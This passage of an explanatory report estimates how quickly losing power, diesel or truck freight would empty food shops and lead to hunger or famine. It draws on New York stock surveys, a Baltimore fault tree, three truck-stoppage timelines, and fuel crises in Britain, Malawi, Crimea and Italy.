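# How quickly the loss of power, fuel and freight would lead to mass hunger

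## How can people go hungry when the harvest has not failed?

In industrial societies, most people live far from the fields that feed them, and city gardens rarely provide much of their food. Workers, machines and vehicles move each crop through silos, mills, factories and warehouses to the shops, and nearly every stage runs on electricity or diesel. If supplies of both failed for long enough, a city could run short of food while grain sat in silos a few hundred kilometres away.

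The question here is how soon people would go hungry if they lost power, fuel or freight alone, whether across a city, a country or the whole world. It assumes that nobody attacks people, farms or food stores, and that the weather and the soil stay as they were. The outage might start with a solar storm, a technical fault or a hostile act against the grid, but the cause matters here mainly because it affects how long the outage lasts. Wars lie behind most recent famines, but they do several kinds of damage at once, so it is hard to tell from them what the loss of a road or a power station did by itself.

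*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models the food supply's dependence on five infrastructures: the electric grid, liquid fossil fuels, the Internet, transportation and the human workforce. Shops and warehouses need the Internet to order stock and take payment. Even a mill with power and grain produces nothing if its staff cannot get to work.

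### From field to kitchen

Bread is a fairly simple food, and it needs all five. For Quzhou County in China, *Improving the sustainability of the wheat supply chain through multi-stakeholder engagement* traces the wheat used to make one day's steamed bread for 10,000 people (1,220 kg, or about 120 grams each). The grain came from roughly 0.16 hectares. Growing it took 20.1 kg of diesel for preparing the land and harvesting, 147 kilowatt-hours of electricity for irrigation and 48.6 kg of nitrogen in fertiliser, as well as seed, phosphate, potash and a little pesticide. None of these quantities is large, but fertiliser is made in factories, and *Environmental Evaluation in Bakery and Brewing Sectors in a Circular Economy Context* describes its production as energy-intensive, so the field also depends on power used months earlier and far away.

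The diesel and fertiliser needed to grow the grain now in silos have already been used, so a shortage of farm inputs would not affect the food supply until the next harvest. A shortage of trucks would reduce deliveries to shops much sooner.

Some countries grow little of the grain they eat. Jordan grows only 3% of its wheat supply, according to *Where in the value chain are we losing the most food?*, which follows the rest from the port to silos, mills, bakeries, shops and homes. A port that could not unload ships would matter far more to Jordanians than a bad local harvest.

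According to *Nutritional Combined Greenhouse Gas Life Cycle Analysis for Incorporating Canadian Yellow Pea*, milling a kilogram of refined flour takes 1.32 kg of wheat and 0.134 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At that rate, the Quzhou grain would yield some 920 kg of flour for about 123 kilowatt-hours, not much less than the irrigation used. The bakery then needs water, workers, and energy to mix and divide the dough, proof it twice (let it rise in a warm place), and mould, bake and cool it. The bread is then packed, stored and driven to the distributor or the shop, often in the bakery's own vehicles, as *Recycling bread waste into chemical building blocks using a circular biorefining approach* describes.

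A shop also needs staff, power for its equipment, a network connection, and utility workers to keep it sanitary (Chodur, Zhao and colleagues, 2018, *Assessing food system vulnerabilities*). Milk and meat, unlike bread, also need a cold chain, meaning refrigeration at every stage between producer and home.

Bread also needs no cooking, which helps in a blackout, whereas flour, rice and dried beans need heat and clean water. Typhoon Faxai struck the Kanto region of Japan in September 2019 and left about 934,000 households without power and 140,000 without drinking water. Full restoration in Chiba Prefecture took around two weeks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* that more than half of the affected households could not manage daily tasks such as cooking and washing over that time. Some of them presumably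 had food at home, such as rice, that they could not cook.

### Stocks, flows and food out of reach

A stock is an amount of food at one moment, such as the loaves on a shelf. A flow is an amount per day: the loaves that arrive, or the loaves that people eat. Most of what a city eats in a month is not in its shops at the start of that month; it arrives along the way. Days of cover, the time a stock would last with no further deliveries, is the stock divided by the daily rate of use:

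days of cover = stock ÷ daily use

A shop that has 900 loaves and sells 300 a day will run out in three days if deliveries stop. If deliveries only fall to 200 a day, the stock shrinks by 100 loaves a day and lasts nine days, so even partial deliveries help a great deal. If deliveries stop and worried customers buy 600 loaves a day, the shop runs out in a day and a half. The city then still has all the bread that people haven't eaten, but it is in their kitchens, and probably not where it is most needed.

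Stocks at different stages do not simply add up either. A silo may hold months of wheat for a city, but the wheat feeds nobody there until a mill, a bakery and a truck have all done their part. (How much food sits at each stage is a separate matter.)

Modern retailers deliberately keep little stock in their shops and rely on frequent deliveries. This just-in-time system saves money, and Kowalska, Lingham and colleagues (2023), in *Food Insecurity*, accept that it keeps prices down. But they worry that it also removes spare capacity and creates pinch points, where one stoppage holds up everything behind it. Eight supermarket chains account for 95% of British food retailing.

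A simulation of Austrian pork supply illustrates how losing a single facility can cause local shortages. *Propagation of disruptions in supply networks of essential goods* (2022) treats supply below 66% of the normal level as critical. When one large distribution centre was out of action, supply fell below that level for almost 2 million people, and to around 40% in a few districts of the capital. When a slaughterhouse was out of action, no district fell below the critical level. The difference was partly due to market share, because the chain that ran the distribution centre sold much more in some districts than in others. The simulation assumes that nobody reroutes supplies, so it overstates the shortages a well-run supermarket would allow. However, a wide outage would also take away the trucks, fuel and working telephones needed for rerouting.

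Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some of the food that farms produced did not reach consumers. Farmers dumped milk, and vegetables rotted in the fields for lack of labour, while panic buying and disrupted European routes strained British supermarkets that held little fresh produce. Lost incomes and higher prices did more lasting damage. Kowalska and colleagues cite figures showing that 161 million more people were food-insecure in 2020 than in 2019. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) attributed the increase to lost incomes and higher prices, and judged that the world's food systems had stayed resilient. The pandemic was a milder disruption than a loss of infrastructure would be, because electricity and diesel remained available.

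### One result from many failures

Chodur and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University used a fault tree to show all these routes to hunger together. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised this kind of diagram in the early 1960s to check the safety of complex systems. The top of the tree is the failure to be avoided, in this case a community's loss of food security. Below it are the events that could cause that failure, then the causes of those events, down to basic events such as an obstructed road. The team's tree for Baltimore has twelve subtrees and draws on earlier research, the team's own expertise and, indirectly, 36 interviews with people across the city's food system.

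Any one of three problems can leave people hungry even when the harvest has not failed. Food may be unavailable because the supply chain or the donation system has broken down. It may be inaccessible because people cannot reach it or afford it. Or it may be unacceptable because it is spoiled, medically unsuitable, or forbidden by their religion.

Logic gates join the levels. An "or" gate passes a failure upward if any of its inputs fails, so the supply chain breaks if production or distribution fails. An "and" gate passes a failure upward only if all its inputs fail. For example, shops beyond walking distance become inaccessible only when cars, bicycles and public transport are all unavailable.

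Most residents lose access to food only if ordinary supply and emergency donations both fail. People who already rely on food banks for part of their diet need both sources to get enough, so losing either one leaves them short. Suppose, for illustration, that each source has a one-in-ten chance of failing in a bad week, independently of the other. Most households then have a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of losing their food, while those that need both sources have a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 chance of going short.

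A wide blackout undermines the assumption of independence. Chodur and colleagues found that the subtrees had much in common, because functions throughout the city's food system rely on the same energy, transport, communications and labour. Food banks also get most of their donations from large food companies. If one blackout stops both sources, the 0.01 in the example becomes 0.1, and the backup adds no protection. When a failure in one service spreads to others that depend on it, engineers call it a cascading failure. Southern China had one in 2008, when an ice storm brought down power lines over a wide area. Water, railways and supply chains failed in turn, and food shortages and rising prices followed in 11 provinces, according to Yang and colleagues.

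The Baltimore team applied its fault tree to two past events. In 2016, Winter Storm Jonas dropped two and a half feet of snow on the city over two days and initially blocked every road. Public transport stopped for two days, and the city did not declare all its streets clear until nine days after the storm began. Farms had lost nothing, but the blocked roads disrupted access to food through two branches of the tree, because residents could not reach shops and delivery trucks got stuck in side streets. The California drought of 2013–2017 cost the country's leading farm state $600 million of output in 2016 alone, but it barely affected Baltimore because buyers found other suppliers or other vegetables.

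These cases are more suggestive than conclusive. The researchers had no count of the people who lost access to food during Jonas. They learned of no harm to health from it, though they would expect some from a longer disruption. Their tree is a prototype without numbers. It shows which failures lead to hunger, but not how long each would take or how many shops must close before retail has "failed". It also stops at the point of sale, so it would not include the stoves that people in Chiba could not use.

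If the network behind benefit cards goes down, this counts as a loss of income in the tree, because the food is still on the shelf but the customer has no means to pay for it.

### What counts as food insecurity, and as famine

By the FAO's definition, which Kowalska and colleagues quote, food insecurity means that a person cannot regularly get enough safe, nourishing food to grow normally and stay active and healthy. The cause may be missing food or missing money. That covers a wide range, from a family that skips meals before payday to one that is starving, so relief agencies need a finer scale. The standard one is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which a partnership of 15 aid organisations and intergovernmental bodies maintains. The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) defines acute food insecurity by its threat to lives or livelihoods at a particular time,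 whatever the cause, so the scale would apply to a blackout as well as to a drought. Its main cut-offs, in simplified form, are these:

| Phase | Food energy per person per day | Acute malnutrition in children | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | about 2,350 kcal | under 5% | under 0.5 |
| 2. Stressed | about 2,100 kcal | 5–9.9% | under 0.5 |
| 3. Crisis | below 2,100 kcal | 10–14.9% | 0.5–0.99 |
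| 4. Emergency | well below 2,100 kcal | 15–29.9% | 1–1.99 |
| 5. Catastrophe or Famine | extreme gap | 30% or more | 2 or more |

The IPC assigns an area the worst phase that at least 20% of its people have reached or passed. Phase 5 is called Catastrophe when it describes a household with an extreme lack of food, and Famine when it describes an area. IPC (2024) sets three conditions for Famine: at least one household in five faces an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. In a city of one million, that is at least 200 deaths a day, compared with fewer than 50 in Phase 1.

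Analysts may classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" when they have clear evidence for two of the conditions and other signs that the area has probably met the third. They cannot base the classification on deaths alone. Under the manual, a lack of food must help explain the malnutrition and mortality, so deaths in a blackout because a hospital lost power or tap water became unsafe would not by themselves count as a famine.

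Famine in this sense is much rarer than acute food insecurity. PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) counts 266 million acutely food-insecure people in 2025, 22.9% of the population analysed, and reports famine in parts of Gaza and Sudan. Before 2025, the IPC had confirmed four famines: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024. The IPC attributes those four mainly to conflict and erratic weather. They show what famine looks like, but they can't reliably show how quickly the loss of power and freight alone would cause one.

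### Empty shelves, widespread hunger, famine

Empty shelves, widespread hunger and famine therefore need to be timed separately. Shelves are empty when shops in an area have run out of most staple foods. Widespread hunger depends on what people eat, and a reasonable marker for it is at least a fifth of households in IPC Phase 3 or worse. This marker is loose because Phase 3 includes families who still just manage to eat by selling things they need. Famine is Phase 5 across an area, with all three of its conditions met.

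Shelves can empty in a rush of buying without anyone missing a meal, and if card payments fail, some people may go hungry while shops still have food. Some households would also be worse off from the start. In 2015, 12.7% of American households were already food insecure, and Chodur and colleagues point out that many very poor families keep little food at home, so a few days without a shop would hurt them first.

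When people can't get enough food, their diet and health suffer first, acute malnutrition follows, and deaths come last. A household can therefore be in Catastrophe well before its district meets the criteria for Famine. According to the IPC manual, help that arrives only after a famine classification is late, because many people will have died by then.

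## How much food is in a city at any moment?

Nobody keeps a running count of the food in a city. Thousands of businesses and many households own it, and much of it changes hands within days. The British government may have a legal power to ask supermarkets about their stocks, but it has never tested that power, according to the National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026). Estimates therefore come from surveys, and New York has one of the few that cover a whole city.

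Superstorm Sandy flooded parts of New York in 2012, and the city government then wanted to know how its food arrived and how much was on hand. In *Five Borough Food Flow*, New York City (2016) describes nearly 600 in-person surveys of shops, restaurants and other outlets, over 50 surveys of chain outlets, and more than 80 long interviews with distributors and retailers. The researchers also built a database of the city's outlets, of which there are about 42,000. On average, these outlets held enough food for four to five days of regular consumption. The average covers some large differences:

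| Type of outlet | Days of stock |
|---|---|
| Warehouse clubs and prisons | 7–10 |
| Chain supermarkets, drugstores, hotels and hospitals | 6–7 |
| Chain convenience stores, and shops that sell one kind of food, such as fish | 4–5 |
| Bodegas (small corner shops) and schools | 3–5 |
| Restaurants, cafés and fast-food chains | 3–4 |

Restaurants lower the average because independent restaurants and cafés alone handle almost 40% of the city's food. Few outlets could stock up much before a storm, since their spare storage was 1% to 27% of their space, depending on the type of outlet.

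These figures are rounded survey answers rather than a stocktake, and they measure how long stock lasts at normal rates of sale. The outlets receive about 19 billion pounds of food a year, or some 24,000 tonnes a day. That is 2.8 kg for each of the 8.4 million residents, far more than most people eat. Tourists and commuters account for some of it, and drinks and waste presumably for much of the rest. The 4.5 days of stock would therefore last longer if New Yorkers ate sparingly.

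Some foods would run out much sooner than average. Suppose half of what a shop sells each day is bread, milk and other goods with one day of stock, and the other half is tins and dry goods with eight days. The shop has an average of 4.5 days of stock, but the goods that make up half its daily sales would be gone after the first day.

Refrigeration is a bigger problem. New York City found that 46% of its food needs to be kept chilled or frozen. If the food on shelves has the same mix as the food passing through the city, only about 2.4 days' worth of the 4.5-day supply would keep without power. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since dry goods tend to sit on shelves longer than fresh ones. In Britain, around 50% of food passes through refrigerated supply chains.

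### How long a stock lasts

If some deliveries continue, the formula for days of cover becomes:

days of cover = stock ÷ (daily use − daily deliveries)

For a shop, "use" means what customers buy, whether or not they eat it. The formula works only while customers buy more than the trucks bring. If the two are equal, the shelves never empty.

It is easiest to measure everything in days of normal use, so that New York's average stock is 4.5 and a normal day's buying is 1. If deliveries stop and customers buy twice as much as usual, the shelves last 4.5 ÷ 2 = 2.25 days. If 30% of deliveries continue and customers buy as usual, they last 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 6.4 days. Other combinations give the following:

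| | No deliveries | 30% of deliveries | 60% of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal buying | 4.5 days | 6.4 days | 11.3 days |
| Doubled buying | 2.25 days | 2.6 days | 3.2 days |

Keeping 30% of deliveries going adds almost two days if people buy at the normal rate, but less than half a day if they buy twice as much. A city that kept some trucks running would therefore gain little time unless it also prevented panic buying.

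Grocery sales could double without any panic buying. CNA, a not-for-profit American research organisation, estimated in a 2017 study of grocery supplies after disasters that people in most urban areas eat about half their calories at home. Grocers supply most of those calories. If restaurants, canteens and schools all closed, people would need roughly twice as much from grocers, and a chain supermarket's 6.5 days of stock would last a little over three. Restaurants would still have food, but it would be in locked kitchens and warming fridges. Britain had a milder version of this shift during the pandemic, when cafés and restaurants closed and demand moved to the shops.

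### Warehouses and grain stores

Warehouses also hold a good deal of food, which is not included in the shops' stock or New York's 4.5 days. According to CNA, American shops have cut their stocks over the last 50 years, but distributors still hold large amounts of food that keeps at room temperature, partly because buying in bulk is cheaper. Big cities also get through tinned tuna, peanut butter and noodles so quickly that distributors must keep a lot of them nearby.

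CNA researchers found that one American metropolitan area had far more shelf-stable food on hand than local planners thought 300,000 displaced people would need in the worst natural disaster. The researchers were testing whether governments should pay grocery suppliers to hold extra food for disasters, and concluded, to their surprise, that this was unnecessary.

This is good news for evacuees, but it is less relevant to a blackout that affects everyone. To use illustrative numbers rather than CNA's, stocks that would feed 300,000 people for a month would feed three million for only three days. The researchers also warned that the food could be trapped in distribution centres for lack of trucks, drivers and fuel. They considered transport the main obstacle for at least the first two to four weeks.

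Full Fact's *Is the UK's food supply hanging in the balance?* (2013) cites industry estimates that British grocery retailers' warehouses held about ten days of stock at normal demand. The estimates are more than a decade old, and they leave out some smaller retailers and foods that bypass warehouses, such as fresh and chilled produce. Because the ten days cover only part of what people eat, adding them to a shop's own stock does not show that Britain has two weeks of food.

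This food is also held in few places. According to research by Tim Lang, a British professor of food policy, reported in Eastern Eye, 12,284 supermarkets depend on 131 distribution centres. That is about 94 supermarkets per centre, so most customers live a long way from the warehouse that supplies them.

*The Resilience of America's Urban Food Systems* (Zeuli and Nijhuis, 2017) mainly examines where warehouses are located in Los Angeles, Madison, New Orleans, New York and Portland, Maine. Zeuli and Nijhuis, of the Initiative for a Competitive Inner City, a non-profit research group, worked with colleagues to interview more than 140 people and map warehouses, shops and roads. The maps don't show how many days of food these businesses hold.

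Supermarket chains usually own their main warehouse, and large warehouses are generally outside the city limits. Corner shops rely more on small independent wholesalers inside the city. Without trucks, these wholesalers would be easier to reach, but they are also less likely to have a second site or an emergency plan. New York is better placed than most cities to reach food without trucks, because more than half of its final deliveries start within the five boroughs. Its largest food hub, Hunts Point in the Bronx, supplies 12% of the city's food, but it specialises in fruit, vegetables, meat and fish, which don't keep long without cooling.

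Much of the five-city study is about disasters that damage buildings. In Los Angeles, for example, 15 of the 22 warehouses that supply supermarkets are in areas that a magnitude 7.8 earthquake would shake badly. A loss of power or fuel alone would leave those warehouses standing with the food inside.

Grain is also stored further back in the supply chain. Finland's government owns enough for about nine months of consumption, according to the National Audit Office, and keeps it in private companies' facilities. Switzerland's stockpiles could feed its population for about three months. Sweden has begun to build up a reserve, and its government is considering mobile mills to process the grain. In *Food Supply*, a reply to a parliamentary question, the minister Eagle (2026) said that Britain had no national food stockpiles and no current plans to create them. Merchants, millers and farmers still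 hold grain in countries without a public reserve, and farmers also hold animal feed. People could eat much of that feed, since it is largely maize, wheat and barley, but none of the city studies counted it.

### Food at home

Food in household cupboards is the only stock that needs no delivery. The evidence on how much there is comes from surveys, and nobody has checked the answers against the cupboards. In a British government survey in 2025, 66% of respondents said they had about three days of food that would keep and needed no cooking. The other third either had less or did not know.

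A year later, the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) asked 10,791 adults about a more severe scenario, a power cut that also cut off their gas and water. Asked how long their household could meet its basic needs without supplies or help, a quarter said a day or less, down from 32% in 2025. Another 41% said two or three days, and 12% said six days or more.

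Basic needs include water and medical help, so some respondents who said "a day" may have had plenty of food but nothing to drink. The answers probably understate how long food would last, and they are an even poorer guide to food that needs cooking. Five kilograms of rice contains about 18,000 kcal, enough to feed one person for more than eight days at 2,100 kcal a day. A family with a sack of rice, a camping stove and clean water could manage for much longer than the survey answers imply.

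How useful each stock would be depends on where it is and what else has failed:

| Where the food is | Can people reach it without trucks? | Can they eat it without power? |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | Yes | Tins, bread and other ready food. Rice, flour and dried beans need a stove and clean water |
| Shops | Usually, if staff can open and take payment | About half keeps without cooling, and some of that needs cooking |
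| Restaurants and canteens | On foot, if someone opens them | Some of it. Much is chilled or needs a kitchen |
| Warehouses | Only people who live nearby | Tins and dry goods. Chilled and frozen food soon spoils |
| Grain stores | Rarely, in a city | Only after milling and baking, or long boiling |

Large cold stores could become a disposal problem if the food in them spoiled. Masterson (2020) recounts in *Urban Food System Resilience and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* that one company in New Orleans lost 52 million pounds of food from its warehouses after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. That is about as much food as all of New York's outlets receive in a day. Katrina caused flooding as well as a blackout, so the loss does not show what a power cut alone would do.

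### Panic buying

Panic buying moves food from shops into homes but doesn't make people eat it faster. In the example with doubled buying, the shelves are bare after 2.25 days, but residents still have half of the 4.5 days' worth of food they bought. Some British shelves emptied early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but the National Audit Office found that the overall food supply held up.

Food is shared unevenly when only some households stock up. Suppose half the households buy three times as much as usual and the rest buy their usual amount. Total buying doubles, and the shelves again last 2.25 days. The households that bought more then have an extra 4.5 days of food each. The others have only what was in their cupboards at the start, which for many is not much.

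Stocking up takes money, storage space, a way to carry the shopping, and time to get to the shop before everyone else, so it is fairly predictable who would go short. Britain's food ministry warned in a 2010 assessment, quoted by Full Fact, that panic buying could leave less for "those consumers less able to respond quickly". Very poor families would also start with less food at home. Charities could help them for a while, but American food pantries get about 75% of their food from regional food banks, according to Zeuli and Nijhuis, and that food has to be transported.

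If shoppers were buying twice as much food as usual, a purchase limit that brought buying back to normal would make the same stock last twice as long and leave some for people who came later. British supermarkets limited sales of tomatoes, peppers and salad in 2023, when bad weather and high energy costs reduced supplies.

### "Three days of food" and "nine meals from anarchy"

People often say that a city, or a whole country, has only three days of food. A single origin for this is hard to find, but Full Fact traced one prominent British version. In June 2013, Sir Malcolm Bruce, chair of the parliamentary committee on international development, said that the UK was "never more than a few days away from a significant food shortage". Several national news outlets repeated the claim, but it was not in his committee's report. The committee pointed Full Fact to evidence from Lang, who had said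 of Britain's food that "it is all on the motorway". When Full Fact asked Lang for specific information to support the claim, he could not provide any.

Lang fairly described just-in-time supply but gave no number of days. Full Fact concluded that Bruce's claim might have some basis but that the committee had given no evidence for it. The ten days of warehouse stock suggest that "a few days" was too short, at least for food that keeps.

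The British government also advises households to store roughly three days of food, which may add to the confusion. That advice is about what people should keep at home, not what shops contain. The measurement closest to three days is for New York's restaurants, which had three to four days of food. Even good figures change as people repeat them. Masterson writes, without giving a source, that supermarkets typically have four or five days of stock. That is New York's average for all outlets, but its chain supermarkets had six or seven.

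"Nine meals from anarchy" expresses the same three days as meals, at three a day, and adds a prediction of anarchy. *'We never drop below 30 toilet rolls'*, a newspaper article about Britons who stockpile, calls it a 19th-century adage but names no source. Writers more often credit the American journalist Alfred Henry Lewis, who used a version of it in 1906. Both dates are earlier than the first supermarkets, so the saying cannot be based on a count of supermarket stock. The surveys of food stocks did not examine public order, so they don't support the prediction of anarchy.

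The saying also starts the count of missed meals too early. If shops emptied 2.25 days after deliveries stopped, a household that shopped normally until then and had three days of food at home would miss its first meal on the sixth day after deliveries stopped and its ninth on the ninth day. A household with one day of food would miss its first meal on the fourth day and its ninth on the seventh. These dates assume no help from neighbours, charities or the state, and no careful rationing at home. They also assume that the household could reach the shops, pay, and eat its stored food cold.

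## How fast do shops empty when trucks or fuel stop?

Three studies, one each for the United States, Britain and Sweden, describe day by day what would happen if every truck stopped at once. The researchers knew how often trucks delivered and roughly how much stock businesses kept, and used expert judgement for much of the rest. None of the studies is based on an observed stoppage of that kind.

### Three timelines

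The American Trucking Associations (ATA), a trade body for road freight firms, expected minor food shortages within one to two days of trucks stopping and significant ones after about three. PetrolPlaza's *USA*, a trade-press summary of the ATA study, adds that the average American filling station needs a delivery every 2.4 days. If trucks stopped at a random moment, the average station would be halfway between deliveries, with enough fuel for 1.2 days plus whatever reserve it kept. This fits the ATA's estimate that stations would start to run out in one to two days.

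Alan McKinnon, then a logistics professor at Heriot-Watt University, did the British study in 2004. In his scenario, all trucks of 3.5 tonnes or more stop at midnight without warning, while vans, cars and buses keep running. He expected people to panic buy, but left this out of the scenario because it would have made the effect on supplies much harder to estimate.

According to Commercial Motor's *Em running*, chilled food, meat and fresh produce would run out very quickly because distribution centres hold no stock of them. Workers move the goods from one truck to another, and all deliveries take place within 24 hours. Most shops sell the bulk of their bread on the day it arrives. A typical burger or pizza restaurant has at most two days of perishable food and four days of everything else.

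The Swedish Association of Road Haulage Companies studied four regions in 2009 and also assumed that nobody had warning to stock up. The International Road Transport Union (IRU), which represents hauliers' associations worldwide, summarised the study in *A Week without Truck Transport* (2010). In its scenario, the stoppage begins on a Monday. By Friday, waterworks can no longer guarantee that tap water is safe, because their weekly delivery of chemicals is late.

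| | United States | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Hit first | Bread mostly gone within a day | Milk and bread gone on day 1, fresh produce on day 2 |
| Food in general | Significant shortages after about 3 days | Most groceries gone after 5 days | Shortages on day 4 |
| Filling stations | First ones dry in 1–2 days | Most fuel gone in 3–4 days | Some dry on day 2, all by day 4 |

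The five-day figure for British groceries comes from McKinnon's *Life without Trucks* (2011). It is a little shorter than the six to seven days of stock that New York's chain supermarkets reported, and it is probably too short for tins and dry goods. But panic buying would bring all of these dates forward. McKinnon thought a stoppage starting on a Thursday or Friday night would empty supermarkets much faster than one starting on a Sunday, so the Swedish study's Monday start is a fairly mild case.

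Some hospital patients would miss meals while the shops still had food. A British hospital with 800 beds needs 3,000 to 4,000 meals a day, and many hospitals order them a day ahead from distant kitchens. McKinnon expected hospital catering to break down within a day. Poultry farmers would also run out of feed within days, and dairy farmers would have to start throwing milk away after two or three days.

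The three timelines are similar, but all of them come from sources tied to the haulage industry. Trade bodies produced the American and Swedish studies, and Commercial Motor, a magazine for the industry, commissioned McKinnon's for a campaign called National Truck Week. The IRU says it published the Swedish findings to raise awareness of how crucial trucks are. All the sponsors had a reason to prefer an alarming scenario, though that doesn't make the delivery schedules wrong.

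Retailers had the opposite interest. Resilience's *Haulier strike could halt UK, says report* (2004) quotes David Southwell of the British Retail Consortium, who rejected McKinnon's forecast of rationing within three days as "panic-mongering". As Southwell argued, shops had coped with temporary disruption before, but they had never faced a total stoppage.

### The fuel loop

Food trucks run on diesel that tanker trucks deliver to filling stations. If the tankers stop, the stations run dry, and then the food trucks stop too, along with any vans that might have replaced them. In the Swedish timeline, firms that switch to vans and smaller trucks are already struggling to make their rounds on the third day.

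According to Commercial Motor, an average British filling station sold 80,000 to 100,000 litres a week, and its tanks held 50,000 to 55,000 litres. Full tanks would last about four days. Since operators did not usually fill them, McKinnon's estimate of three to four days is close to the best case.

Cars would stop more gradually. Britain had 25 million, and motorists filled up about once a week, so roughly a seventh of cars would run out each day after the pumps closed. If the pumps closed after three days, 29% of cars would have no fuel after five days, and half would have none midway through the seventh. McKinnon's 2011 article says half of cars would be out of use after five days, whereas the 2004 news report says by the end of a week. The later date fits his inputs better. The timing matters for food because drivers, bakers and shop staff have to get to work.

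Delivering fuel by truck uses very little of it. A tanker delivered about 28,000 litres. Assuming a large truck burns about 35 litres per 100 km, a full load of diesel would power trucks for a total of 80,000 km, and a tanker making a 100 km round trip would burn about 0.1% of what it carried. A country with some fuel left could therefore keep its tankers and food trucks running for a long time, if other drivers did not use up the fuel first and the depots could still load it.

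Railways and ports could not easily make up for a loss of trucks. When McKinnon studied Britain, few factories or warehouses had a direct rail link, and no shops did. A train could bring flour to the edge of a city, but trucks would still have to take it to the bakery and deliver the bread to the shops. About 6,300 containers arrived at British ports each day, more than half of them at Felixstowe or Southampton. Without trucks to take them away, the ports would have to stop unloading ships within a few days.

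### Britain, September 2000

Part of this happened in Britain in September 2000, when hauliers and farmers blockaded oil refineries and roads over steep rises in fuel prices. McKinnon writes that the blockade caused a national crisis within three or four days, about as long as he later estimated filling stations would last without deliveries.

The blockades lasted about a week. Many trucks kept running throughout, although nobody seems to have measured what share of freight stopped. Some supermarkets limited sales of bread and milk towards the end, but food did not run out nationally.

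The economic losses were much smaller than those McKinnon expected from a total stoppage. The Institute of Directors, a business group, estimated that the protests cut economic activity by 5%. McKinnon estimated that the economy would lose half a week's output from a week with no trucks, or about ten times as much. The British Retail Consortium put lost retail sales at £200 million, mainly in non-food shops. But some researchers thought that one or two more days of blockades would have made things far worse, so lucky timing may explain part of the difference.

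### Malawi and Crimea, 2026

In Malawi, the fuel shortage was still unresolved in mid-November. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Completely messed up everything’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report from Blantyre, describes drivers queuing for hours or all night and a reported limit of 20 litres a day. The energy regulator published daily lists of the stations due to receive fuel, but drivers could not count on deliveries. One man paid 30,000 kwacha (about $17) for two litres on the black market, more than two and a half times the usual price.

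The Malawian case is better evidence about fuel than about food. The report covers motorists and small businesses, and doesn't give the share of fuel lost or a date when food shops ran short. Most Malawians live in the countryside and many grow their own maize, so even a severe fuel shortage would affect their food supply differently from that of a European city.

In the weeks before the end of June, Ukraine stepped up attacks on supply routes and energy infrastructure serving Crimea, which Russia has annexed. *‘I Don’t Know When This Will End’* (Talipova, 2026) describes a woman in the port city of Sevastopol who spent hours with friends trying to get a QR code that would let her buy 20 litres of petrol.

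On 25 June, after a day without electricity, one Sevastopol resident said that the markets and half the shops were closed. РБК-Україна's *Блекаут і паливна криза у Севастополі* (2026), which carried the residents' accounts, attributes this partly to the blackout and partly to a lack of petrol, which kept sellers from getting to work. The price of potatoes had risen from 50 roubles a kilogram to 100 a week earlier, and then to 150. Another resident said that food was available but people were sweeping it off the shelves, and one in the Balaklava district found the shelves empty.

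These are a few anonymous accounts, published by a Ukrainian outlet about a city under Russian control, and nobody has estimated how much fuel was lost. They describe shops closing for lack of staff, which the truck timelines mostly leave out, but they can't show what the fuel shortage would have done without the blackout. The shortage had not ended by 30 June.

### Italy, October 2026

The Italian protests are the best test of the timelines, because reporters followed them almost daily. Diesel cost nearly 40% more than a year earlier, and hauliers and farmers across the south blocked roads in protest. However, the first serious loss of fuel came when steelworkers from Taranto blocked the entrance to an Eni refinery on 12 October in protest at the closure of their plant (Williams, 2026, *Empty shelves in supermarkets due to protests against high fuel prices*).

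Three days later, about 150 of Eni's 270 filling stations in Apulia (56%) had run out of fuel, according to trans.info's *Italy trucker protest disrupts fuel and food supplies* (2026). This is broadly what the studies would predict, though other companies' stations may have done better. Tankers bringing fuel from elsewhere in Italy met roadblocks and traffic jams.

Food shortages followed about a day later. On 16 October, Zazoom's *Scaffali vuoti! Emergenza nei supermercati italiani* (2026) carried reports of empty shelves in some shops. The next day, the town of San Severo was short of flour, eggs, milk, fruit and vegetables. Except for flour, which shoppers may have been stocking up on, these are the foods that the studies expected to run out first.

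On 19 October, protesters blocked loading and unloading at supermarket warehouses around Naples. By the next day, some shops in the surrounding region of Campania were only about half stocked, and fruit and vegetables had not arrived for several days. Sicily had shortages of fresh pasta, packaged cheese and meat, which ABC News' *Trucker protest leaves supermarket shelves and gas pumps empty in southern Italy* (2026) attributes partly to stockpiling.

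Il Post's *A Napoli la situazione è critica* (2026) reports that on 22 October many products were missing from supermarkets in Naples and almost every filling station was out of petrol. Some of the few stations still open charged up to €2.70 a litre, and police guarded several after drivers had rushed them with jerrycans. The next day, Il Post's *Al Sud le proteste degli autotrasportatori stanno finendo, ma non in Campania* (2026) reported that health services could not promise to transport patients by ambulance.

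The government ended the protests by promising tax credits, approving €105 million in aid and warning drivers of criminal penalties, a warning reported in Euronews' *Italy's truckers' protests leave supermarket shelves empty and airports without fuel* (2026). Sicilian trucks were moving again by 21 October. The ministry had accepted almost all the Sicilian hauliers' demands, according to John's *Truck protest* (2026). The pickets on Campania's motorways were gone by the morning of 23 October, and police had escorted fuel deliveries through the night, according to il Giornale's *Tir, rimossi tutti i blocchi stradali* (2026).

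Later that day, Российская газета's *На юге Италии сняты блокировки дорог, но сохраняется дефицит топлива и продуктов* (2026) reported that shelves were filling gradually and many stations still had no fuel. McKinnon had expected recovery from a total stoppage to take weeks, because factories and trucks have little spare capacity and shoppers would be refilling their cupboards at the same time.

| Episode | Length | Fuel or freight lost | Food shops | What ended it |
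|---|---|---|---|---|
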